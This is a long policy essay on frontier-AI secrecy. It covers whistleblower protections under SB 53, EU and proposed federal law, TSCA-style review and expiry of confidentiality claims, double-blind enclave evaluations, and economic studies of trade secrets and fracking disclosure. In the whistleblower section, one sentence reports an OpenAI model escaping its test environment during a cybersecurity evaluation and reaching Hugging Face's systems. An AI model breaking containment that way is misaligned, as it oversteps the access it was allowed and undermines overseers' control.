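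OpenAI backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It removed the non-disparagement term from its standard papers and released former employees from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Those it released could now criticise OpenAI, but they still had to keep its confidential information secret.

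In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. The signatories asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed, but accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily.

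### Reporting a suspected violation of law

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal statute under which companies sue over stolen secrets, also gives whistleblowers immunity. A person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements, and they cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee they failed to tell.

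This immunity does not stop the company from firing her. Its text covers only trade-secret claims, not claims for breach of contract, although courts often refuse to enforce a contract against someone who reported a crime to the authorities. She may also have to defend a lawsuit for some time before the immunity ends it. Her legal risk is greater if she takes files than if she only describes what she saw. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts declined to dismiss the case at the outset because it could not yet tell what he had taken or whether he planned to use it only to investigate wrongdoing.

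Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code prohibits employers from retaliating against any employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation of law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 made this protection much more useful to people at AI companies by creating new legal duties for developers, whose violations employees can report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may now tell the authorities that her company has made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failed to report a critical incident, or ignored its own safety framework.

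### Reporting a catastrophic risk under SB 53

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger even if no law has been broken. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, as published by FindLaw, applies if the employee reasonably believes that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". She may tell California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not punish her for the report, or make or enforce a contract that prevents it. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that companies therefore can't use a broad non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreement to get around the law.

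The protection applies only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), protected any employee of a large developer. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late changes for narrowing eligibility, though it is unclear by how much they did. LawAI notes that the employee provisions count a theft of model weights as a critical incident even if it causes only loss of property, so everyone who works on information security might qualify. But a court could limit the term to the few people who work on catastrophic risk. Contractors are excluded, although developers often hire them to test models, and the section does not mention former employees.

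The danger must also reach SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, usually more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. An employee who expects 40 deaths, or hundreds of deaths spread across separate incidents, has no protection under this rule. The definition also excludes cyberattacks that a person directs the model to carry out, however large.

If a company retaliates, the employee's main difficulty is proving why it acted. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right. SB 53 makes such cases easier for the employee, who only has to show that her report contributed to the punishment.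 The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. But this rule would probably not have helped the executive, because her reported concerns don't sound like catastrophic risks as the statute defines them.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must send the person who reported monthly updates and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in a report. However, the law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify the person who reported. The channel is open to anyone who reports in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee who reports honestly but on weak evidence could therefore lose her job if the company identifies her.

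The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a business with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat because she can recover damages and legal fees. She can also ask a judge for a quick temporary order, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking out.

### What changed in Europe in August 2026

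The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety and data protection. Since August 2, 2026, it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects current and former employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, as well as relatives and colleagues whom the company might punish in the whistleblower's place. Companies cannot remove these rights by contract. Disclosing a trade secret in a report is lawful if the report meets the directive's conditions.

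The employee can report to her company, a national authority or the AI Office, which opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. She needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The directive covers past breaches and those very likely to happen, as well as conduct that is technically legal but defeats the purpose of the rules.

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a reckless release that is legal in California may still violate European law. As a result, fewer dangerous releases fall outside the whistleblower rules. An engineer in San Francisco can report a model sold in Europe to the AI Office, but the national laws that implement the EU whistleblower directive would probably not protect her if her employer fired her in California.

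### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. It would cover reports of violations of federal law, failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art model. The danger would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. Whistleblowers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a manager. If the company retaliated, they could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no contract or arbitration clause could take these rights away.

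Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. They also find gaps in the bill. It does not clearly forbid a company to take back equity, the threat Kokotajlo faced, and a court might consider a private company's shares too speculative to value. AIWI, a nonprofit that Koch founded to support employees at AI companies, adds that the bill may not cover evaluators whom a developer hires to test its models, or employees who report violations of state AI law. An employee who reported a violation of SB 53, for example, would have to show that the company had also broken federal law or mishandled a substantial danger.

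Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill with five colleagues from both parties in May 2025. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But POGO, a watchdog group, reported in September that the Senate had failed to bring its defence bill to the floor in a 50–46 vote, and that negotiators might work from the committee's version instead. In that case, the amendment would become part of the defence bill only if the negotiators added it. The original bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

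Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, combines whistleblower protections with a three-year restriction on state laws. If Congress wrote that restriction broadly enough, employees might gain federal protection but lose some of their protection under California law.

### A dangerous release that breaks no law

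Suppose a large developer in California gets the bad biological result and publishes an accurate summary of it. The score is below the threshold in the company's safety framework, so the company follows the framework and releases the model. A researcher on its biological-risk team thinks the threshold is far too high and that the model could help someone kill thousands of people. As far as she knows, the company has broken no law.

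| Rule | Whom she may tell with legal protection |
|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Nobody, because she suspects no violation |
| California's general whistleblower law | Nobody, for the same reason |
| SB 53 | The Attorney General, a federal authority, her managers, or a covered colleague who can investigate |
| EU directive, if she works in Europe | Her company, a national authority or the AI Office, if she reasonably believes that the release breaches the AI Act |
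| Proposed federal act | A regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress or her managers |

The researcher's position under SB 53 is fairly good, because she works on the risk she wants to report and expects far more than 50 deaths. A colleague in sales who read the same result would probably have no protection, and a contractor who ran the test would have none. The law may not protect the researcher if she writes to her senator, since LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

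She would be wise to see a lawyer before doing anything else. The lawyer might find a violation she has missed, such as a misleading sentence in the published summary, and she could then also use the protections for reporting illegal conduct. Violations are easier to find if the company's framework makes specific promises. A framework that only commits the company to "appropriate" testing is hard to violate, so vague drafting reduces both what employees may safely report and what the public can learn.

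If she gives the result to a newspaper, none of the American rules in the table protects her, because each lists the people she may tell and none includes journalists. The federal immunity also requires her to disclose the secret in confidence, and publishing it would end its secrecy. The First Amendment does not help her keep her job, because it restrains the government rather than private employers. The EU directive sometimes protects people who go public, for instance if the authorities have not acted on a report within three months or if there is an imminent danger to the public, but the disclosure must still concern a breach of EU law. She can more safely criticise the release using only the published summary, at least after leaving, provided that she has not signed a non-disparagement agreement.

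Most employees of American developers therefore have no protected way to report a serious risk that breaks no law. New York is an exception. Its general whistleblower law covers contractors and former employees, and LawAI notes that it applies to significant harm to even a single person. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the lack of protection with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government might have had no protection, because a weak test environment is not clearly illegal.

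Protection also does little good if the recipient of the report cannot act on it. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The release could therefore go ahead even if the researcher's report were fully protected.

### Whether wider exceptions would expose secrets

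Employers can reasonably object to protecting every report of a danger, because danger is less clearly defined than a violation of law. People at AI companies sincerely disagree about what is dangerous, and almost any advance in a model's abilities could be called a risk. If employees can decide for themselves what counts as a danger, they may disclose training methods or security details that the recipient does not need. An engineer caught copying files for a new employer could also claim that he had meant to warn the government.

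The usual reply is that telling an official does not make the information public. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, and a federal official who leaks a company's secrets can go to prison. The company keeps its trade secret because the official has to keep it confidential. These protections would not excuse an engineer who gave files to a competitor.

This reply is convincing for regulators and prosecutors but weaker for Congress. Members can reveal information in a speech or a hearing, and the Constitution protects them from being sued for it. The federal bill does not require a whistleblower to ask for confidentiality or to leave out technical details her warning does not need. Congress could add both conditions without making it much harder to report a danger. The researcher could tell a senator the score, the threshold and why she thinks the threshold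 is wrong without handing over the laboratory methods.

The bill may also protect whistleblowers less than employers fear. It forbids retaliation for a "lawful act", but it does not extend the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act to reports of dangers that break no law. If the researcher's report contained a trade secret, the company could argue that disclosing it was unlawful and that the bill therefore did not protect her.

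## Choosing a narrower secrecy rule

Employees take a large personal risk when they report a danger, often to pass on information that no official had the right to demand. Lawmakers could make such reports less necessary by changing who decides what a developer may keep secret. They have five main options, which they can combine. The table runs from the mildest to the strongest:

| Rule | Who decides what stays secret | Who has to prove what | Who learns more |
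|---|---|---|---|
| Required reasons | The developer | The developer must explain its claim, but nobody tests the explanation | The public learns what kind of information is missing |
| Official review | An official, subject to appeal | The developer must show that its claim is valid | The public, if the claim fails |
| Expiry date | The developer at first, then an official | The developer must justify any extension | The public, but only after some years |
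| Restricted disclosure | The legislature, when it names the recipients | Nobody, because secrecy is no reason to refuse | A regulator, auditor or evaluator |
| Public-interest exception | Usually the developer at first, then an official or a court | The legislature can put the burden on either side | The public, even if the information is a real trade secret |

American law already combines reasons, review and expiry dates for secrets about industrial chemicals, so there is some evidence of how well they work.

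### Making companies give reasons

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, chemical companies send information about their products to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They can claim some of it, such as a chemical's name, structure or use, as confidential business information. The EPA checks that the company has clearly identified what it wants to keep secret, certified the claim and, for most kinds of information, justified it. The company must also supply a public version. If it hides a chemical's identity, it must give a generic name that still describes the structure.

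AI laws could copy the generic-name requirement. A developer that redacted the threshold in its safety framework would then have to give a range instead, whereas SB 53 lets it leave a gap and explain why. A legislature could also require developers to answer set questions about each redaction: which ground covers it, who outside the company already knows the information, and what a competitor could do with it. The company in the invented framework, which defended four redactions with one sentence, would have had to be more specific.

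This rule fails if nobody reads the answers critically, because a developer can then repeat the same plausible reason every year and lose nothing by claiming too much secrecy. Some companies will claim less if an executive has to sign a certificate. For the others, the reasons are useful mainly to someone with the power to reject them.

### Having officials check the claims

The EPA has that power. Within 90 days, it is supposed to decide every claim that hides the identity of a chemical already on the market. For other kinds of information, it reviews every fourth submission. It must give written reasons for a denial, and the company can appeal to a federal district court.

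The results have changed a great deal over time. The table compares figures from National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics* with later ones from EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*:

| Decision | By June 2019 | By April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in full | 523 (91%) | 6,483 (61%) |
| Approved in part | 34 (6%) | 1,168 (11%) |
| Denied in full | 5 (1%) | 3,042 (28%) |
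| Denied at least in part, with time left to appeal | 10 (2%) | Not listed separately |
| Total | 572 | 10,693 |

By 2025, the EPA had rejected at least part of a confidentiality claim in about two of every five cases it decided. It reviews every fourth submission regardless of content, so these were not only suspicious claims. This suggests that companies claim too much when they expect little scrutiny, and AI developers have had even less scrutiny than chemical makers. But the totals do not separate bad claims from missing paperwork. The EPA also changed how it counts cases in 2021, so the two columns are not strictly comparable.

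The EPA's early decisions show how review can fail. EDF, an environmental group, criticised a set of them in which the agency had approved 97.8% of claims at least in part. The EPA explained 608 full approvals with the same sentence, which stated little more than that the company had met the legal requirements. Outsiders could not tell what kind of information most of the claims covered, or whether the EPA was right to approve them.

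Review is also slow. In April 2025, 17,364 cases were still awaiting an EPA decision despite the 90-day limit, far more than the agency had decided in almost nine years. AI officials would have far fewer documents to read, but delay would do more damage because a developer may replace a model within a year. A legislature could therefore require that, if officials miss their deadline, the developer publish any score or threshold it has withheld only as a trade secret. The rule should not cover laboratory methods, which someone could use to cause harm.

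One of Hattingh's two proposed amendments to state AI laws would create a review procedure for redactions. The developer would send its redactions and its reasons to the Attorney General, who would check them against the legal standard. If the Attorney General objected, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to give the public the information it needs. The developer would then publish the corrected document. The state could make review compulsory or optional, assign it to an independent body, and decide how strong the developer's evidence must be.

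Letting companies suggest another wording would probably settle many disputes without going to court. For example, a company that did not want to reveal its exact threshold could offer a range. Hattingh also notes that federal rules on hazardous chemicals let members of the public petition for a challenge to a secrecy claim. By contrast, a reader of a Californian safety framework can only complain to the Attorney General, who does not have to act.

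Buccafusco and colleagues discuss putting the burden instead on whoever requests the information. A watchdog group would deposit money, which the company would keep unless the disclosed information revealed harm to society. This would discourage careless requests, but it suits AI safety badly. A test result showing that a model is safe is also worth publishing, but the group that requested it would lose its deposit.

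Under the present state laws, even perfect review would leave real trade secrets hidden, however much the public needs to know them.

### Letting secrecy run out

Most confidentiality claims under the chemicals law last ten years. The first ones began to expire on June 22, 2026, ten years after Congress rewrote the secrecy rules. The EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before a claim expires, according to Mondaq's *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire*. A company that wants another ten years must apply at least 30 days before the expiry date and justify the extension. If it does nothing, the EPA may publish the information without notifying the company again (EPA 2026).

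Under this narrower rule, a secrecy claim expires unless the company renews it, whereas an ordinary trade secret lasts until somebody exposes it. Companies will probably let many old claims lapse because the information no longer matters to them, so officials can spend their time on the claims that companies still care about.

According to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), the agency must review every extension request, not just one in four. Secrecy for a chemical's identity has a single expiry date, set by the first claim the agency approved, so a second company cannot restart the period. An AI law would need a similar rule, because developers publish a new version of their framework at least once a year and could otherwise claim a new period of secrecy for the same redaction each time.

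The same presentation also shows two weaknesses. If the agency is late in sending a notice or deciding on an extension, the information stays secret, which matters given the agency's backlog. And unless the secret is a chemical's identity, the company can ask the agency to rely on the company's justification from ten years earlier, even though the expiry date is meant to test whether that justification still holds.

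Ten years of secrecy would be far too long for most information about AI models. One or two years would be more sensible for a figure such as total training compute, which becomes less useful to rivals as the industry advances. One of OpenAI's agreements with researchers already limits confidentiality to two years, except for trade secrets. An expiry date should end only commercial secrecy, because instructions that could help someone make a weapon remain dangerous. It should not apply to model weights, since publishing them would let anyone run the model without its safeguards.

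### Showing a secret to a few people

Some information is too sensitive to publish but too important for a developer to keep to itself. Oxford Law Blogs criticises the EU's AI Act for failing to distinguish public disclosure from confidential disclosure to a regulator. That criticism seems overstated, since the Act gives officials documents that the public never sees, but the distinction matters for any new law. Publication may help a competitor copy a system. That risk is much smaller if the recipient must keep the information confidential, so the company has a much weaker reason to refuse.

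Restricted disclosure also avoids the argument over what counts as a trade secret, because the developer has to hand over the information whether or not it is one. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office gets full reports on advanced models, and Illinois's audits will also use restricted disclosure. Brundage and colleagues describe ways to protect the most sensitive material. A developer could show it to only some of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict NDA, or have an AI system summarise documents that no outsider may read. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full audit report, while the public could get a redacted version.

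How much readers can trust the published conclusions depends on what the auditors saw. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company says. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company at the highest level, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

Regulators could also share information with more people without publishing it. *Free the Information* argues that many American agencies already have the authority to disclose companies' secrets in the public interest, sometimes including real trade secrets, and proposes that they do so in a controlled way. An AI regulator with this power could, for example, let university biologists study a developer's test methods if they agreed to keep the methods confidential.

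The main danger is that the few chosen auditors miss a problem, or depend too much on the company to report it, while nobody else can check. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between audit work and industry, and answer to a body that could withdraw their accreditation. Standard terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor.

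Companies may also resist confidential disclosure. In March 2026, the chemical maker Arkema sued the EPA to prevent disclosure of its secrets under a protective order, which limits who may see material in a lawsuit and how they may use it. Mondaq's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* reports that Arkema considers the order too weak and the disclosure too broad. An AI law should therefore specify who may see the information, for what purpose and under what security, to leave developers less to dispute later.

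### How a double-blind evaluation works

When an outside evaluator tests a model, the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the evaluator doesn't want to reveal its questions, because the developer could train the next model on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which neither side has to trust the other with its secret.

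They use a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the company that runs the machine cannot read it. Each chip contains secret numbers that the manufacturer put there, and it uses them to sign statements that outsiders can verify. A test has six main steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents the enclave. Whoever rents it can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
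2. Both sides carry out attestation. The enclave produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software it is running, and each side compares this with the fingerprint of the software it expects. If they differ, it sends nothing.
3. If necessary, each side provides a fake version of its model or questions so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads its questions and the code for the test. Everything travels through encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
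5. Each side reads and approves the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own, in which case a program checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. None of those operations can send data out of the enclave.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down. The result would normally consist of totals, such as the share of dangerous requests that the model refused.

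The fifth step matters most, because encryption does not protect the questions if the program inside the enclave copies them and sends them to the developer. The method restricts what hidden code can do, so each side can keep some of its code secret but cannot use that code to steal the other's data.

### What the trials have shown

OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software, first tried the method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect. The whole process took 28 minutes, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took just over a minute. The participants spent the rest of the time preparing and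 approving the test, even though they were all on the same call.

The 2026 pilot used real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights it does not publish. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with AILuminate benchmark prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test for content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's answers. AVERI decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them, rather than receiving only totals.

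Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, a figure they take from the chipmaker NVIDIA. They conclude that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. That is plausible, but they base it partly on the tiny 2024 trial, and they do not say how long the lawyers and engineers took in 2026. If they are right, standard contracts would do more than faster chips to make such tests common. They hope for an automatic check as simple as the lock icon that shows a website is secure.

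The pilot did not fully achieve the mutual protection the design is meant to provide. Google's code for running the model included proprietary parts that the team could not replace in time, so nobody could inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The test also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators therefore had to trust the company they were testing more than they would have if an independent firm had run the enclave.

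Everyone also has to trust the chip makers. The guarantees would fail if a manufacturer leaked the secret numbers or worked with the cloud company. Researchers have also found ways to attack earlier enclaves. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is small enough to run on one chip, but the largest models need many, and the timing of the traffic between those chips might reveal something about the model.

Even a perfect double-blind test would show only how a model behaves, not what it was trained on, how the company uses it internally, or whether managers ignored a warning. The evaluator would also need to know that the developer had uploaded the same model it sells, and would still need a contractual right to publish the result.

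The American government is interested in the method but has not committed to using it on frontier models. In March 2026, CAISI signed a cooperative research agreement with OpenMined to study how to evaluate AI systems while keeping models, data or test questions confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the research will inform voluntary standards and that evaluators might measure, for example, effects on workers and productivity. If the method works for larger models, developers will find it harder to argue that an outside test would endanger their weights, and a legislature could reasonably require them to take part.

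### Publishing real trade secrets in the public interest

Hattingh's other amendment would stop developers from redacting information as a trade secret, even if it really is one, when the public needs it to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact the information on other grounds, such as public safety. In the invented framework, the company would probably have to publish its threshold and the conditions for release, but it could keep the details of the biological task secret.

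There are precedents for a narrower rule. Hattingh points out that California already excludes certain health and safety data from trade-secret protection, and that Pennsylvania can require information about storage tanks that affects public health or safety, even if it is a trade secret. Kilic also favours public-interest exceptions, arguing that trade-secret law lacks the clear limits that apply to patents and copyright. The main international treaty on intellectual property does not appear to prevent such exceptions since, on Kilic's reading, it requires countries only to provide remedies against dishonest commercial practices.

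Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, share the concern about poor public understanding of AI but oppose this solution. They expect exceptions to trade-secret law to be uncertain, over-inclusive and ineffective. They might be right, given Hattingh's wording. People could argue for years about what the public needs in order to be "reasonably" informed. Hattingh accepts that outsiders sometimes need databases or weights to understand a risk, so a broad reading could expose a developer's most valuable secrets. Because the developer applies the exception first, a company that wanted to hide something could decide that the public did not need it.

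Keller and Aplin would rely instead on the participation of third parties and on new forms of stewardship in the public interest. They think this suits a right to know that changes over time and that the public should drive. A steward might be an independent body that examined developers' secrets at the request of researchers or patients' groups and told them what it could. It could respond to a new danger much faster than a legislature. But it would still have to decide what to publish, and without a legal standard its decisions might be as uncertain as a court's.

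The disagreement is largely about whether lawmakers can specify in advance what the public needs to know. They can for some things. A law that required developers to publish their scores on dangerous-capability tests would be neither vague nor over-inclusive, and it would not require them to disclose model weights. Hattingh allows a list of such specific disclosures to supplement the general clause. It seems better to start with the list and have an independent reviewer apply the general clause to anything unforeseen, such as a new kind of test. Developers would then have less room to decide in their own favour. A legislature should adopt the exception early, since developers that have come to expect secrecy may have a stronger claim to compensation.

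### Matching the rule to the information

The mildest rule that works depends on who needs the information and how good the developer's reason is for hiding it. Reviewing the developer's secrecy claim should be enough for an evaluator's name or a safety threshold, because a claim that either is a trade secret would probably fail. A reviewer might accept that rivals could learn something from a dangerous-capability score, so the law should name these scores in a public-interest exception. Restricted disclosure is better for laboratory methods, because the developer has a good reason to keep them secret and only a few experts could use the details.

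The table assumes that some other law already requires the developer to record and report the information.

| Information | Who needs it | Mildest rule that would reach them |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of material a redaction hides | Readers of the document | Required reasons |
| Name of an outside evaluator | The public | Official review |
| Threshold in a safety framework | The public | Official review |
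| Names of the main public datasets used in training | Copyright holders and researchers | Official review |
| Total training compute | Researchers and policymakers | Expiry after one or two years |
| Full list of training data with proportions | Regulators | Restricted disclosure |
| Laboratory methods behind a biological test | Regulators and auditors | Restricted disclosure |
| Why a safeguard failed | Regulators, and other developers that rely on it | Restricted disclosure, with a power to warn those developers |
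| Model weights | Evaluators, who need to test the model but not to keep a copy | Restricted disclosure through a double-blind evaluation |
| Score on a dangerous-capability test | The public | Public-interest exception that names such scores |

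## Estimating what narrower secrecy rules would cost

Developers object to most of these rules because, they say, disclosure is costly. Anthropic and xAI have both warned that it would help competitors. Copying by rivals is one possible cost, but several others arise even if the information never becomes public.

### Which costs depend on publication

| Cost | If the information is published | If only a regulator, auditor or evaluator sees it | Who pays |
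|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker incentives to invest | Possibly large for a training method, small for a test score | Small, unless the information leaks | The developer, then everyone who would have used the next invention |
| Faster copying by rivals | Yes, at home and abroad | Only through leaks or staff who change jobs | The developer, while rivals and customers gain |
| Help to attackers | Yes, for laboratory methods and unfixed flaws | Only if someone steals it from the recipient | The public |
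| Less voluntary cooperation with testers | Likely, if bad results come out | Possible, if the tester reports to a regulator | The government and the public |
| Fewer candid internal records | Yes | Yes | Regulators, courts and the company's own staff |
| Legal expense | Yes | Yes, though with less to argue about | Developers and taxpayers |

Restricted disclosure mostly removes the first three costs, and a double-blind evaluation reduces them further, but the loss of candour remains. A researcher who expects a regulator to read her notes may raise a worry by telephone instead of in writing, and a company may fear a regulator that can fine it more than it fears a newspaper. Lawmakers can limit the damage by requiring particular tests and records, so that a missing record is a violation.

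Developers' cooperation matters only where testing is voluntary, as it is with CAISI. The few large companies involved would have some legal expenses, but these would probably be small for them.

Economists have studied the first two costs in other industries. Their results are useful, although none of the studies measures the effect of publishing a safety test.

### What stronger secrecy laws did to research

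American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act at different times, which lets researchers compare companies that gained stronger protection with companies that had not yet gained it. In *Law and Innovation*, Png (2017) built an index of how well the law protected trade secrets and compared it with spending on research and development between 1979 and 1998. The Act was associated with 3.2% more research spending at the average pharmaceutical company and 3.1% more at the average maker of computers and office equipment. Png found no significant change among makers of soap and cleaning products or of industrial machinery.

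This is the best evidence that secrecy law encourages investment, and it partly supports developers' argument. The gains appeared among larger companies and in high-tech industries, which seem to resemble AI. But the gains were small, and they came from strengthening protection for every kind of secret at once, whereas a rule that made developers publish their biological test scores would remove protection from a tiny part of what they know. On the other hand, trade secrets already had some legal protection before the Act, so the 3% figure is little evidence of what would happen if a government abolished protection for training methods altogether.

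Stronger secrecy also reduced what companies disclosed. A patent publishes the invention, so others can build on it, and in *Secrecy and Patents*, Png found 38.6% fewer patents under the Act. States might have adopted the Act because of other changes among local inventors, so Png used the adoption of three other model laws from the same period to isolate its effect. Ganglmair and Reimers (2024), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, found that the fall was disproportionately large for processes, which are harder for outsiders to work out from a finished product. Their simulations suggest that the lost disclosure can have large effects on later inventions.

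Narrower secrecy rules might therefore return some knowledge to the public through patents. This effect would be smaller in AI than in other industries because algorithms are hard to patent.

*Trade secrets and innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) studied a harsher form of secrecy, the inevitable-disclosure doctrine, under which a court can stop an employee from joining a rival if she could not do the new job without using her old employer's secrets. It compared the patents of inventors in states that changed their position on the doctrine with those of inventors elsewhere, and found that stronger protection for employers made innovation worse. The results fitted better with a loss of motivation than with the more obvious explanation, that ideas stop mixing when people can't move. Inventors who cannot easily leave have less reason to show other employers how good they are.

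Contigiani and colleagues measured innovation by patents. If companies respond to stronger secrecy protection by patenting less, as Png found, some of the apparent decline in innovation is only a decline in publication. Contigiani and colleagues accept that this shift probably explains part of their result. The result also applies only weakly to California, whose courts reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine. It gives lawmakers a reason not to strengthen employers' control over AI researchers, but it doesn't show that publishing the researchers' work would be harmless.

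### What fracking companies copied from one another

Fracking, in which companies pump water, sand and chemicals into rock to release oil or gas, is a closer comparison. The choice of chemicals can greatly affect how much a well produces, and companies keep their mixtures secret rather than patent them. In 2010, states began to require companies to publish the ingredients for each well.

Pennsylvania is an especially useful case because it introduced disclosure of fracking chemicals in two stages. From February 2011, companies had to report their chemicals to the state regulator, and from April 2012 they also had to publish them on FracFocus, a public website. *Learning by Viewing?* (Fetter, Steck and colleagues, 2018) uses the earlier reports, obtained through records requests and other means, which show what each company was using before its rivals could see that information.

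During the first stage, the information was close to secret. In a later draft, Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021) explain that a visitor had to file a request and wait three or four weeks for an appointment, and could then read about 25 documents a day. Many of the reports took more than a year to appear in the state's subscription database.

The researchers compared the mixtures of 4,862 wells, two at a time. For each pair, let A be the share of the first well's chemicals, by concentration, that the second well also used, and let B be the share of the second well's chemicals, by concentration, that the first also used. Their similarity score is AB / (A + B − AB). It is 1 if the mixtures are the same and 0 if they have no chemicals in common. If both shares are 80%, the score is 0.64 / 0.96, or about 0.67.

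Most companies did not rush to copy their neighbours. Pairs of wells drilled by different companies scored about 0.19 lower on similarity than pairs drilled by the same company, and this gap shrank by only about 0.01 when the later company could have seen the earlier well's ingredients.

Wells did produce more gas, however, if their mixtures resembled those that the most productive companies had recently published. For an otherwise average well drilled by a company called Hunt in the northeast of the state, the model predicts 403,000 cubic feet of gas per foot in the first six months if the resemblance is at the 25th percentile and 520,000 if it is at the 75th. Resembling a good mixture that was still secret made no significant difference.

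That last result is odd, because a mixture should work equally well whether or not the engineers know that someone else has used it. Fetter and colleagues suggest that companies also learned other things from the published forms, such as where a mixture had worked and therefore in what kind of rock. They had not settled this in the draft. If they are right, a published recipe is most useful to a company in circumstances like the original developer's.

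Companies also seem to have experimented less after publication became compulsory. Fetter and colleagues called a well experimental if its mixture did not fit into any cluster of similar mixtures among the previous 1,000 wells. The share of wells that were experimental fell from 6.6% to 3.8% overall, and from 10.3% to 3.5% among the most productive quarter of companies. The share of other companies' wells that followed one of this group's experiments rose from 0.06% to 0.64%.

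The fall in experiments is much less certain than the copying. The method needed 1,000 earlier wells for comparison, so the "before" period is only seven months, and the most productive companies drilled 11 experimental wells in it. The study had no comparison state, and an industry may experiment less simply because it has learned what works. The estimate has also changed considerably. NBER's *Fracking Disclosures by Firms Spur Productivity, Slow Innovation* (2019), which summarises the first version of the paper, reports a fall from 15% to 5.7% at high-productivity companies.

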